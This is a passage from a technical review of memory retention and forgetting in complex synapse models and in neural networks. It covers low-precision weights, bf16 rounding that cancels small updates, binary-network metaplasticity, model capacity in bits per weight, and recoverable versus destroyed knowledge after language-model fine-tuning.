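Lahiri and Ganguli, in *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, asked how well any synapse of this general kind could retain memories. They considered synapses with two visible strengths and $M$ internal states, allowing any pattern of transitions between the states. According to Fusi, they found that the signal-to-noise ratio can start at about $\sqrt{N}$, falls at least as fast as $e^{-t/M}$ until about $M$ memories have arrived, and falls as $1/t$ after that. The memory lifetime is therefore at most of order $M\sqrt{N}$.

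A simple synapse has $M = 2$ internal states, and its $\sqrt{N}$ lifetime is about the best possible for that number. Only more states can extend it. The cascade adds states one at a time, so 18 levels on each ladder give 36 states. In a chain, each variable can take its values independently of the others, so the numbers of levels multiply. With 14 variables of 40 levels each, there are about $10^{22}$ combinations, and the bound no longer matters in practice. Lahiri and Ganguli found the best ratio separately for each age of memory, so possibly no single synapse reaches the bound at every age. Zenke and Laborieux note that existing models fell short of the bound.

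The individual variables don't need much precision. In the simulations, each hidden variable needed fewer levels than the faster one before it, and the slowest needed only two. Replacing the strength by its sign, so that the network had only weak or strong synapses, lowered the signal-to-noise ratio slightly but didn't change its decay. In their later paper on low-precision synapses, Benna and Fusi describe digital versions that need only a few bits each. So a synapse that appears to have only two strengths might still have a very long memory.

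### A masked memory that returned

Giotis, Manouras and colleagues showed in *Palimpsest Memories Stored in Memristive Synapses* (2021) that electronic devices can mask a memory and bring it back. They used titanium dioxide memristors, components whose resistance depends on the voltages they have received. A voltage pulse causes a large change in resistance that fades within seconds and a small one that stays. The lasting changes add up, and the resistance drifts back towards the value they have set, much as the level in the visible beaker returns towards the level in the hidden one. The researchers read each device as 1 if its resistance was below a threshold and 0 if it was above.

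The experimenters wrote the pattern 101100 into six devices 15 times, with 30 seconds between writings, and then wrote the opposite pattern, 010011, three times. After the first two attempts, the opposite pattern was not fully stored, because the three devices that had to change from 0 to 1 resisted the change. On the third attempt, all six devices switched. The original pattern later came back without being written again.

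Each writing of the opposite pattern made the recovery slower. To estimate how reliable the recovery was, Giotis and colleagues measured the random noise in the devices and included it in 200 simulations. After the third writing, at least five of the six bits returned to their original values in more than 80% of the runs. The experimenters chose each threshold to best fit the recorded behaviour of the devices, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is.

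They simulated longer sequences using 100 synapses modelled on the devices. They stored 10 random patterns, wrote one "long-term" pattern twice, and then presented 500 new random patterns, one every 10 seconds. For roughly the first 100 of these, the network matched the new pattern best only briefly before the long-term pattern became the best match again. Later patterns remained the best match for longer, and eventually the long-term pattern often failed to recover before the next new pattern arrived. The long-term pattern was also weakening throughout, even while it kept recovering.

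Writing the long-term pattern more often protected it better but made new patterns harder to store. After five writings, none of the first few tens of new patterns ever became stronger than the long-term one, and after six, none of the first few hundred did.

Immediately after the third writing of 010011, a reading of the six bits would have shown only the new pattern, although the devices still held the old one. A synapse's visible strength and a slower variable behind it can store opposite values, and overwriting one need not overwrite the other. The master weights behind an artificial network's coarse weights are a similar hidden record. The old value can reappear on its own only if something carries it from the slow variable back to the visible one, as happens in the chain and the memristors but not in the cascade.

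### Balance, lifelike memories and real synapses

Both theoretical models work best when strengthening and weakening are balanced. The imbalance that spoiled the simple 15-level synapse's performance did far less harm to a 15-level cascade, and adjusting the probabilities of moving down the ladders removed almost all of that harm.

The chain is more fragile. Benna and Fusi could vary the tube widths at random by half their average value with only a modest effect, but even fairly small imbalances between strengthening and weakening lowered the signal-to-noise ratio considerably. With a $1/\sqrt{t}$ decay, halving the ratio cuts the lifetime to about a quarter. Such imbalances make the levels drift towards one end of their range, as they do in simple synapses with many levels. Benna and Fusi suggest that a synapse could correct for this by scaling down whichever kind of change is more common,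 as long as the mix of events does not fluctuate too much. An extra leak anywhere along the chain would also cap the lifetime, no matter how many slow variables lay beyond it.

The calculations also rely on the earlier assumptions of unrelated memories and an ideal observer. Benna and Fusi tested the ideal-observer assumption by simulating two simple networks that had to retrieve what they stored, and in both the number of memories grew in proportion to the number of neurons. But the 4.6 years in the table would require a billion independent synapses, and a fully connected network has far fewer independent synapses than connections.

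Faces are a more realistic test than random patterns because they resemble each other. In *Face familiarity detection with complex synapses*, Li, Stefanini and colleagues (2023) found that a memory system with complex synapses could recognise many faces. This is encouraging, though recognising a face as familiar is easier than recalling it. Zenke and Laborieux report that attempts to use the cascade model in deep artificial networks had limited success, and they suspect that unbalanced weight changes and related memories were among the reasons.

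Experiments on real synapses support the existence of hidden variables much better than they support either model. Fusi cites work by O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang showing that synapses become more resistant to weakening after a long series of strengthening events, as both models predict. Other experiments led to the "synaptic tagging and capture" hypothesis, in which an event first marks a synapse with a temporary tag, and the change lasts only if the synapse then captures newly made proteins. Models of these experiments need at least three interacting variables per synapse. This falls far short of evidence for 14 variables with evenly spaced timescales, and Benna and Fusi allow that some of the slower ones might belong to other neurons or brain regions.

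Human forgetting often follows a power law too, but the exponent varies a lot between experiments and people rehearse what they have learned, so Benna and Fusi proposed a direct test on a single synapse. An experimenter would strengthen and weaken it in random order about 1,000 times and measure how well its strength at one moment predicts its strength later. If the synapse works like the chain, that correlation should fall linearly with the logarithm of the delay. The strengthening and weakening would have to balance throughout, and finding the right balance could take as long as the experiment. Estimating the average strength from the same recording would also make a slow decay look faster than it is.

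## Do networks with low-precision weights forget as bounded synapses do?

Networks with low-precision weights usually do not forget as bounded synapses do. A bounded synapse forgets because each new memory changes the only record the synapse has. A network with low-precision weights often keeps a more precise record as well, and when it doesn't, many new memories leave the weights unchanged.

The answer depends largely on when the weights are rounded. Developers can train directly in low precision, so that every update changes a rounded weight and no finer copy exists. They can train with master weights, computing the network's output from rounded weights but adding each update to a more precise copy. Or they can train at high precision and round the finished model once. Rounding once can undo part of the most recent training, but it cannot overwrite a series of memories. Only direct training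 in low precision resembles the synapse models, and even then rounding tends to preserve old content.

### How a rounded weight loses an update

Many developers store weights in bfloat16, or bf16, a 16-bit number format. It covers about the same range as a 32-bit number, so weights almost never reach its limits, but it keeps only 8 significant binary digits. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) gives the gap between neighbouring values as 1/256 to 1/128 of the weight.

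Near a weight of 0.02, the allowed values lie about 0.00012 apart. Suppose each training step adds 0.00001 to the weight. Rounding to the nearest allowed value undoes the increase, so even a thousand such steps would leave the weight unchanged. A 32-bit copy of the weight would accumulate the increases. After six steps it would have moved 0.00006, just short of the halfway point at 0.000061. The seventh step would take it past halfway, and the rounded weight would increase by 0.00012.

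In bf16, rounding generally cancels any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight. In Parisi's network, an update has no effect only when it would push a synapse past the end of its range, but a small update to a bf16 weight can have no effect anywhere in the range and in either direction. The weight then keeps its old value and stores nothing of the new item, whereas in a palimpsest new items overwrite old ones.

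### Training with no finer copy

Singh measured how often this happens in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. For the smaller one, SmolVLA, Singh compared the weights before and after every hundredth training step. At the default learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, 79–99% of the weights did not change. At a tenth of that rate, 96–99.95% did not change. When Singh kept a 32-bit copy of the weights, a step left at most 0.2% of the copy's weights unchanged. Based on the sizes of the weights alone, the share left unchanged at the default rate could have been as low as 12%, but most steps were much smaller than the learning rate.

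The lost updates made the robots worse at their new tasks, especially at the lower learning rate:

| Model and learning rate | Success with most weights in bf16 only | Success with a 32-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, default | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, one-tenth of default | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5, default | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5, one-tenth of default | 5.1% | 80.9% |

SmolVLA's gap at the default rate shrank to about 4 points when the robot revised its plan more often. Singh trained each model only two or three times per setting, on one set of simulated tasks, so other models may show different gaps. But the gaps at the lower rate are far too large to be due to chance.

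Singh did not test whether the models kept more of their earlier abilities. They probably did, because losing small updates acts like a lower learning rate, which generally reduces forgetting. But the protection would be uneven. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, trained a language model with half a billion weights directly in bf16. Rounding froze 99% of the weights at the lowest of three learning rates, about 90% at the middle one and 36–46% at the highest. The weights that still moved were the small ones, because the values bf16 allows are closer together near zero.

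A model's behaviour can also change while its low-precision weights stay the same. Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the bf16 Cast*, studied ternary language models, in which most weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 times a shared scale. Training adjusts a finer "latent" value behind each of these weights. In one experiment they kept the latent values of a Microsoft model in bf16 and fine-tuned it on school maths problems. None of the ternary values had changed by the end, but the share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose by 56 points. The gain must have come from other numbers in the model. Most of it was probably better formatting, because the share of answers ending in the right number rose by only 5 points, which could be chance.

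Stochastic rounding preserves the effect of small updates without storing a higher-precision copy of the weights. It rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. In the example above, an increase of 0.00001 would have an 8% chance of moving the weight by 0.00012, so the weight moves by the right amount on average. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that this made bf16 weights perform nearly as well as 32-bit ones when training a model from scratch.

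Coarser formats are harder to train in. In *ECO*, Nikdan, Zandieh and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 30 million to 800 million weights in an 8-bit format without master weights. Training broke down at every size with rounding to the nearest value. Stochastic rounding worked, but the largest model had a loss (prediction error) of 2.95 on new text, compared with 2.53 for standard training with master weights. Their method, ECO, reduced this to 2.54. It adds each rounding error to the momentum, a running average of past updates that the training algorithm stores anyway, so the lost part of an update can still move the weight later. That arguably makes the momentum a hidden state, although Nikdan and colleagues do not use the term.

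### What master weights keep

Most low-precision training still uses master weights, because so many updates are smaller than the gaps between allowed values. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this effect in five language models with half a billion to 7 billion weights, trained with reinforcement learning (here, rewarding correct answers). Each training step left about 99% of the bf16 weights unchanged, even though the training signal was nonzero for about 99% of all weights.

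At Miahi and Belilovsky's learning rate of 0.000003, a weight near 0.02 would need about 21 full-size steps in one direction before its rounded value changed. But the master weights keep the small updates, which can eventually add up to a change in the rounded value. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which a full course of reinforcement learning changed 5–30% of a model's weights.

The part of a master weight that rounding removes fits the definition of a hidden state, though applying the idea to bf16 training is an inference. The hidden variables in Benna and Fusi's chain pull a synapse back towards its older strength, whereas a master weight changes before its rounded copy does and moves that copy towards the newest updates. This helps the network learn, but it doesn't tend to restore what an earlier task stored.

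Developers often release only a rounded version of a trained model, so any change that has not crossed a rounding boundary is lost. Shiromani repeated one training stage of the language model OLMo-2 1B using master weights. Rounding the result to bf16 returned about 48% of the weights to exactly the values they had before that stage.

Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured how much of a deliberately small update survives rounding. They trained an adapter, a compact set of extra weights, for a model with 120 billion weights and merged it in. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of one rounding step. The table compares the total size of the change before and after rounding.

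| Format of the released model | Share of the update's size that survives |
|---|---|
| bf16 | 34% |
| Mixed 8-bit and 4-bit | 7% |
| The 4-bit parts alone | 0% |

In bf16, the part of the update that survived rounding pointed in a very different direction from the original update. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Rounding keeps the changes that are large relative to their weights, whether or not they matter most for the task. An adapter trained in the standard way lost most of its benefit when merged. Sandha and colleagues avoided this by rounding the merged weights at every training step, so that training could adapt to what would survive. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that unlearning updates can also be small enough to disappear.

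Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned a ternary model, Falcon-E, on maths problems at a very low learning rate, then converted it with its developer's software, which first rounds the latent values to bf16. That rounding alone reversed 96% of the changes fine-tuning had made from 0 to 1 or −1. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format fell from 58.8% to 0.8%. When only the final number was checked, accuracy fell only to 47.1%, so much of the learning survived. At the developer's recommended learning rate, which is 160 times higher, rounding reversed only 0.6% of these changes and had no detectable effect on accuracy.

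### Learning inside a rounding cell

Rounding maps a whole interval of values, called a rounding cell, to one allowed value. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, use the space inside the cells to teach a 4-bit model new facts without changing the 4-bit file. They store a separate, more precise offset for each weight and confine it to the cell with the formula

$$w = \hat{w} + M \tanh(z)$$

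where $\hat{w}$ is the 4-bit value, $M$ is the largest offset allowed and $z$ is what training adjusts. Since $\tanh(z)$ always lies between −1 and 1, rounding $w$ gives $\hat{w}$ again. Across ten 4-bit models, the method stored 83–99% of a set of real facts.

Here the limits really do bind. Each task uses up some of the room that earlier ones left, and in a model with 1.7 billion weights the remaining room shrank by a factor of 0.78 to 0.85 per task. If each task can store a fixed fraction $x$ of what the previous one stored, the total is

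$$1 + x + x^2 + x^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-x}$$

so even an endless series of tasks stores only a finite amount. Liu and colleagues estimate the limit at 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first task stored. A total of 2.9, for example, corresponds to each task storing about two-thirds as much as the one before. They report an exception, a published model that stored more per unit of remaining room as the series went on.

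The model retained only 19.3% of the first task after learning five more, but 84.8% when training included examples from earlier tasks. This resembles palimpsest forgetting, but unbounded networks also forget earlier tasks, so the bounds may not be the cause.

The in-cell model gradually loses its ability to learn, whereas Parisi's network keeps accepting new patterns indefinitely. One likely reason is that the tanh curve flattens near the edges of the cell, so an offset close to an edge hardly responds to training, even when training pushes it back towards the middle. In Parisi's network, a synapse at its bound responds fully to the next inward push.

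Rounding the updated model into a new 4-bit file restores the weights' room to change. Liu and colleagues did this after every second task in a series of six, and also mixed in old examples. Their 8-billion-weight model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned about each earlier task. But recall of newly taught facts fell by about half over the series, from 0.76 to 0.38 in one of the two runs.

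### Why binary networks still forget

In a binary network, every weight is either +1 or −1. During training, each one also has a higher-precision hidden weight, whose sign sets the binary weight. Each training step computes the network's error using the binary weights but applies the correction to the hidden ones. A binary weight therefore flips only when its hidden weight crosses zero.

*Synaptic Metaplasticity in Binarized Neural Networks* (Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues, 2020) compares the hidden weight to the hidden levels in the cascade model. If a binary weight is already +1, further upward pushes do not change the output, but they enlarge the hidden weight, which makes a later flip harder. The paper proves for a simplified problem that large hidden weights belong to the binary weights whose flipping would most harm performance on the task just learned.

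Even so, standard binary networks forget catastrophically. Laborieux and colleagues trained one on six versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed way. Afterwards it scored 97.4% on the sixth version and roughly 8–13% on the others, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2021), in a summary also titled *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks*, explain that the protection grows only in proportion to the hidden weight. If each push moves the hidden weight 0.01 closer to zero, a weight of 1 reaches zero after 100 pushes and a weight of 2 after 200. Training on a new task can easily produce that many pushes. In the cascade model, protection grows exponentially with depth.

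Their remedy changes one step of the training. If an update $\Delta$ would move a hidden weight $W$ away from zero, it applies in full. If it would move the hidden weight towards zero, the rule becomes

$$W \to W + \Delta\left(1 - \tanh^2(mW)\right)$$

where $m$ sets the strength of the protection. With $m = 1.35$, the value they used, a hidden weight close to zero moves almost normally. At a hidden weight of 1, only 24% of the push gets through, and at 2, less than 2%. The table gives the accuracy on each task after all six, including a control in which the researchers protected weights at random.

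| Task, in order of training | Standard | Random protection | Modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 29.0% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 29.0% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 9.3% | 32.7% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 35.1% | 96.4% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 47.7% | 96.7% |
| 6 | 97.4% | 96.8% | 97.3% |

A palimpsest should lose its oldest memories first, but the standard network had lost almost everything about the fifth task after learning one more. Either this is a different kind of forgetting, or a single task is enough to overwrite all the earlier ones. Random protection produced forgetting more like a palimpsest's, with lower accuracy on older tasks.

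The modified rule did about as well as elastic weight consolidation, which requires the boundaries between tasks to be specified. It worked much worse in a network with full-precision weights, which could keep no more than three tasks above 90%. The size of a full-precision weight is a poor guide to its importance because an important weight stops changing once it reaches its best value, whereas the hidden weight in a binary network keeps growing after the binary weight is right.

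Strong protection eventually leaves too few weights free to learn. When Laborieux and colleagues trained the network on ten tasks, it stayed accurate on the earliest tasks but was less accurate on the last, which is the reverse of a palimpsest. They also tried Benna and Fusi's chain of hidden variables, but it did not protect memories properly without changes. They attribute this to the order of training, since successive updates from one task are highly correlated and the theory assumes uncorrelated updates. After they adjusted the flow between the hidden variables, the network forgot its oldest tasks gradually while learning new ones well.

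### Do rounded language models forget less?

In *When Less is More*, Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025) report that networks with low-precision weights do forget as bounded synapses do. They trained 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a language model with 8 billion weights on language understanding, then mathematics, then programming. When the training included no examples from earlier subjects, the 16-bit model lost about 30 points on language understanding. The 8-bit and 4-bit models lost less, and the 4-bit model also did better at programming, solving 40% of the test problems compared with 20% for the 16-bit model.

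Zhang and colleagues suggest that rounding adds noise that acts as a regulariser, stopping the model from fitting the newest task too closely. The seemingly simpler explanation of lost updates does not fit the experiment. Training left the rounded weights alone and changed only adapters, which the researchers kept at higher precision, so rounding could not cancel any updates. Lost updates should also have made the rounded models worse at new subjects, as they did for Singh's robots.

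The rounded weights never changed, so their rounding errors were the same at every training step. Regularisers that work through noise usually draw fresh noise each time, and it is unclear why a fixed error would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues offer the noise explanation only as a hypothesis. They did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, so the differences could partly be chance. They also give conflicting accounts of whether rounded models need more or fewer old examples to prevent forgetting.

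In *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training*, Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion. They trained a model with a billion weights for 10,000 more steps on web text, either in bf16 or with about 60% of its weights rounded to 8 bits. They reported "equal forgetting" in the two versions and attributed it mainly to the learning rate. The table shows scores on two multiple-choice tests of existing knowledge.

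| Test and learning rate | bf16 | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 0.0001 | 26.66% | 26.73% |
| MMLU, 0.00001 | 43.36% | 43.17% |
| ARC-Easy, 0.0001 | 42.51% | 41.33% |
| ARC-Easy, 0.00001 | 51.56% | 51.01% |

The MMLU scores at the higher learning rate are weak evidence of equal forgetting, because guessing alone would give about 25% and neither model's score could fall much further. On ARC-Easy, which is more informative, the higher learning rate lowered the bf16 model's score by 9 points and the 8-bit model's by nearly 10, while rounding lowered scores by about 1 point at most.

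Cheng and colleagues' result is the better guide to training that changes all of a model's weights, though it comes from one small model. Neither study tests the bounded-synapse theory, because Zhang and colleagues trained only the adapters, and training like Cheng and colleagues' normally keeps master weights.

### When the bounded-synapse law would apply

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions assumed in the synapse calculations, so what follows is an inference from the theory. For a network to forget as bounded synapses do, its rounded weights would have to be the only record of what it learned, with no master weights or stored rounding errors kept alongside them. Their range would also have to be narrow enough that they often reach its limits. That could happen with 4-bit weights on a fixed scale, but is very unlikely with bf16.

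Updates would also have to move weights by whole levels. Rounding to the nearest level leaves a weight unchanged when the update is small, but stochastic rounding gives a small update a small chance of moving the weight a full level. This closely resembles a synapse that changes with a low probability.

If upward and downward steps were also equally common and unrelated to each other, Barrett and van Rossum's formula would give a rough memory lifetime. With 16 levels, if each update moved every weight one level, the square of the signal-to-noise ratio would fall by a factor of $e$ every 26 updates. If only one update in 100 moved a given weight, the same fall would take about 2,600 updates.

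Real fine-tuning is unlikely to meet this last condition, because training on one subject tends to push a weight the same way many times in a row. A random walk takes on the order of 256 steps to cross 16 levels, but a weight that always moves in the same direction takes only 15. A long run of similar examples could therefore erase older content much sooner than the formula predicts. Testing this at 4 bits would require a network that can learn without a higher-precision copy of its weights. When Nikdan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-bit language model without such a copy or their error correction, training broke down even with stochastic rounding.

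## Do language models forget because they run out of room?

Running out of room is rarely the reason language models forget. A large model can store far more than a short fine-tuning run teaches it, yet such a run can make it fail on most of what it knew. Much of that knowledge is still in the weights, though long training destroys some of it. Very small models trained on enormous amounts of text are an exception, because they can fill up.

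### Forgetting with room to spare

Limited storage in the connections causes both the collapse of an overfull Hopfield network and palimpsest forgetting in bounded synapses. Zenke and Laborieux show that catastrophic forgetting in trained networks can happen even when the network has spare capacity, though it resembles overwriting and they use the term "palimpsest property" for it too.

Their example splits handwritten digit recognition into five tasks. The network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. After the first task it gets nearly every 0 and 1 right, but after the second its accuracy on them is close to chance. Yet the same network can learn all ten digits if the training mixes them from the start. So some setting of its weights handles every digit, but training on one pair at a time fails to find it. While the network learns 2s and 3s, training corrects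 only its errors on those digits, so nothing restores its accuracy on 0s and 1s.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same thing in a tiny language model with 2 million weights. They taught it addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, one after another, and learning each new skill wiped out its performance on the earlier ones. They then repeated the training with one change. Before each new task, they had the model generate examples of the earlier tasks and mixed these into the new training data. This time the model forgot nothing, so 2 million weights were enough for all four skills.

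A network can also forget less without seeing any old examples. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, repeated earlier work on elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training error:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^*)^2$$

Here $w_i^*$ is the value that weight $i$ had after the old task, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On shuffled and rotated digits, a network of the same size kept more of its performance on the first task with the penalty than without, though it sometimes learned later tasks slightly less well.

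### How many bits a weight can hold

Researchers measure a model's capacity by how much easier it makes guessing the data it learned. Suppose a person's birth city is one of 200, all equally likely. Specifying the city takes $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits. If a trained model gives the right city a probability of one half, specifying it takes only one more bit, so the model has supplied the other 6.6.

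Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this to invented biographies that gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. These total 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million weights and counted only what the models had learned about the facts, not the wording around them. The best models held about 2 bits per weight, and none held more than 2.3. To reach 2 bits, the models needed each fact to appear about 1,000 times in the training text.

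Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences instead, so that the models could only memorise. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per weight for models trained in bf16. Training in 32-bit precision doubled the size of each weight but raised its capacity by only 9%.

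Newer estimates vary more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the random-data method on another family of small models and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters instead of whole models.

| Study | What the model stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 100 times | 1 |
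| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts seen 1,000 times, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, bf16 | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 32-bit | 3.83 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random data | 0.78–0.83 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random tokens, in an adapter for a 1.5-billion-weight model | at least 2.00 |

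*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per weight, a range that now looks too narrow. Models may also store less factual information when trained on ordinary text than on these clean datasets. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models that saw each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much factual information as models trained without the junk.

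### What a fine-tuning run adds

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. A fine-tuning run that taught it 10,000 new facts of 50 bits each would add 500,000 bits, about 63 kilobytes, or 0.003% of that capacity. At 0.8 bits per weight, the share would still be under 0.01%.

A trained model may have little of that space free, though. Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of data. That is 3,500 times the 2-gigabyte total, so the model could well be full. But even a full model would not have to lose much. If each new bit replaced one old bit, adding the 10,000 facts would erase 0.003% of what the model had stored.

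Forgetting in practice can be far worse than that. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts, one at a time, to a model with 4 billion weights. (One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C.) When they taught each fact by repeating the same sentence in two formats, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts, even though 20 sentences are too few to fill 4 billion weights.

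When the researchers used 24 varied examples for each fact, the model answered 46% of questions correctly. The varied examples contained more text but caused less forgetting, the opposite of what we would expect if the model were running out of room. A further experiment showed that forgetting depended on how the researchers taught the later facts. After learning ten later facts by repetition, the model correctly answered 8–9% of questions about an earlier fact, compared with 44–48% after learning ten from varied examples. How the researchers had taught the earlier fact had no clear effect.

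### Small models that fill up

Marek and colleagues also produced a model that was short of room. They trained two models with 6 million weights each, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, and then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To protect the models' English, they penalised any change in their predictions on text the models had generated before fine-tuning. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing English, but the heavily trained one could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Adjusting the strength of the penalty only changed the balance between the two languages.

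The 8-billion-weight model in the example above was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight, which is between these cases. Marek and colleagues report that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so a few models in use may be close to full. This is uncertain because most of their own models had at most 46 million weights, and they inferred spare capacity from model size and training length instead of measuring it.

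A heavily trained model may also forget more for a reason unrelated to room. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined whether capacity was the whole explanation by fine-tuning four models of about a billion weights at several learning rates. They compared the runs at points where they fitted the new data equally well, and found that higher learning rates lowered scores on tests of general ability. Lack of room cannot explain this, since each comparison used the same model, trained on the same data until it fitted that data equally well.

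Rofin and colleagues found a likely reason in the first 100 training steps. Longer steps changed the model's internal features roughly in proportion to their length, but their benefit on the new data grew more slowly. A model that learned in large steps had therefore changed more by the time it reached the same error than one that learned in small steps.

### Knowledge that fine-tuning hides

A model's accuracy can fall because it has lost knowledge or because it has stopped using it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people and then on questions about the same people. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

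The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in this training, retrained each with a single pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining did not include the answers to the test questions, so it could restore the model's ability to answer but could not supply the answers. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of training scored 96%. Zheng and colleagues call this recoverable loss of performance "spurious forgetting".

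They also tried to prevent the drop. The table gives final accuracy on both sets of questions.

| Training on the new people | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| 20% of old data mixed in | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| 50% of old data mixed in | 80.6% | 99.9% |

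Freezing layers adds no information about the old people, so the 33 points it saved must reflect knowledge that unprotected training had only hidden. Mixing in old data works better, as it did when Liu and colleagues taught new facts to 4-bit models. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports a similar benefit for 43 pairings of a biological term with a catalogue number that a model knew before fine-tuning. The model was 90% less likely to get a pairing wrong afterward if it had appeared in the fine-tuning data.

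Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how a few training steps can hide so many facts. They trained a model on two groups of invented people, A and B, with a separate list of possible attributes for each group. They then trained it on new people whose attributes all came from B's list. Accuracy on A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as this training continued, although the new data never mentioned anyone in A.

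Questions about different people share much of their wording, so the model represents them in similar ways. If $\alpha$ is the shared part of those representations and $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts, the internal state $h_a$ for an old fact $a$ changes at a rate of about

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states shift together. Suppose someone is from Boston, and the model scores Boston 5, Chicago 3 and Paris 2 as their home town. Only Paris is on the new list. A shift that adds 4 to every city on the new list raises Paris to 6, so the model answers "Paris". But Boston still scores higher than Chicago, and subtracting the shift would restore the right answer. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift from their model's scores, the collapse disappeared.

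The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each internal state to a fixed length. A large shared shift takes up most of that length and leaves little for the differences between people. This does no harm while the model's guesses about the new people are wrong anyway. Once the model has learned the individual answers, the shift interferes with them, and further training reduces it.

They found the same collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an existing language model, using real facts that it had recalled correctly before fine-tuning. The old facts partly came back during training when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when the new facts were about real products and their makers. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of company, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never reversed it.

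Even then, most of the old facts were still there. Palit and colleagues calculated how fine-tuning had changed each weight matrix and removed the largest single direction of that change. This restored most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edited model also lost some of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on the new facts, it recalled more old ones than the unedited model had. The method requires the original weights, so it can diagnose forgetting but is not much use to someone who has only the fine-tuned model.

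### Knowledge that fine-tuning destroys

Training also changes each old fact's internal state differently, and these changes accumulate. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on A began to fall again after the recovery, slowly and permanently. Subtracting the shared shift could not prevent this decline, because the old states had moved apart. When the new people's answers came from both lists, accuracy declined slowly without the sudden collapse. The 4% of answers that Zheng and colleagues could not recover at the end of training may have been lost to an early stage of the same process.

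It is less clear how much large training steps destroy. Palit and colleagues found that higher learning rates made the initial collapse deeper, but that part of the forgetting reversed once the model had learned the new facts. Some of the general ability that Rofin and colleagues saw disappear at high learning rates may therefore have been hidden rather than lost. They also found that the models' internal features changed more at those rates, which makes real loss plausible but does not establish it.

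O'Neill and colleagues looked for remnants of their invented facts by measuring the probability the model assigned to a plain statement of each one. In 54 cases, the model had been taught a fact by repetition but by the end failed every question about it. The median case kept 69% of the increase in log-probability from the original teaching, so later training had weakened the trace without removing it. But a model can assign a sentence a higher probability without being able to use the information in it, so this result does not show that the missing answers could be recovered.

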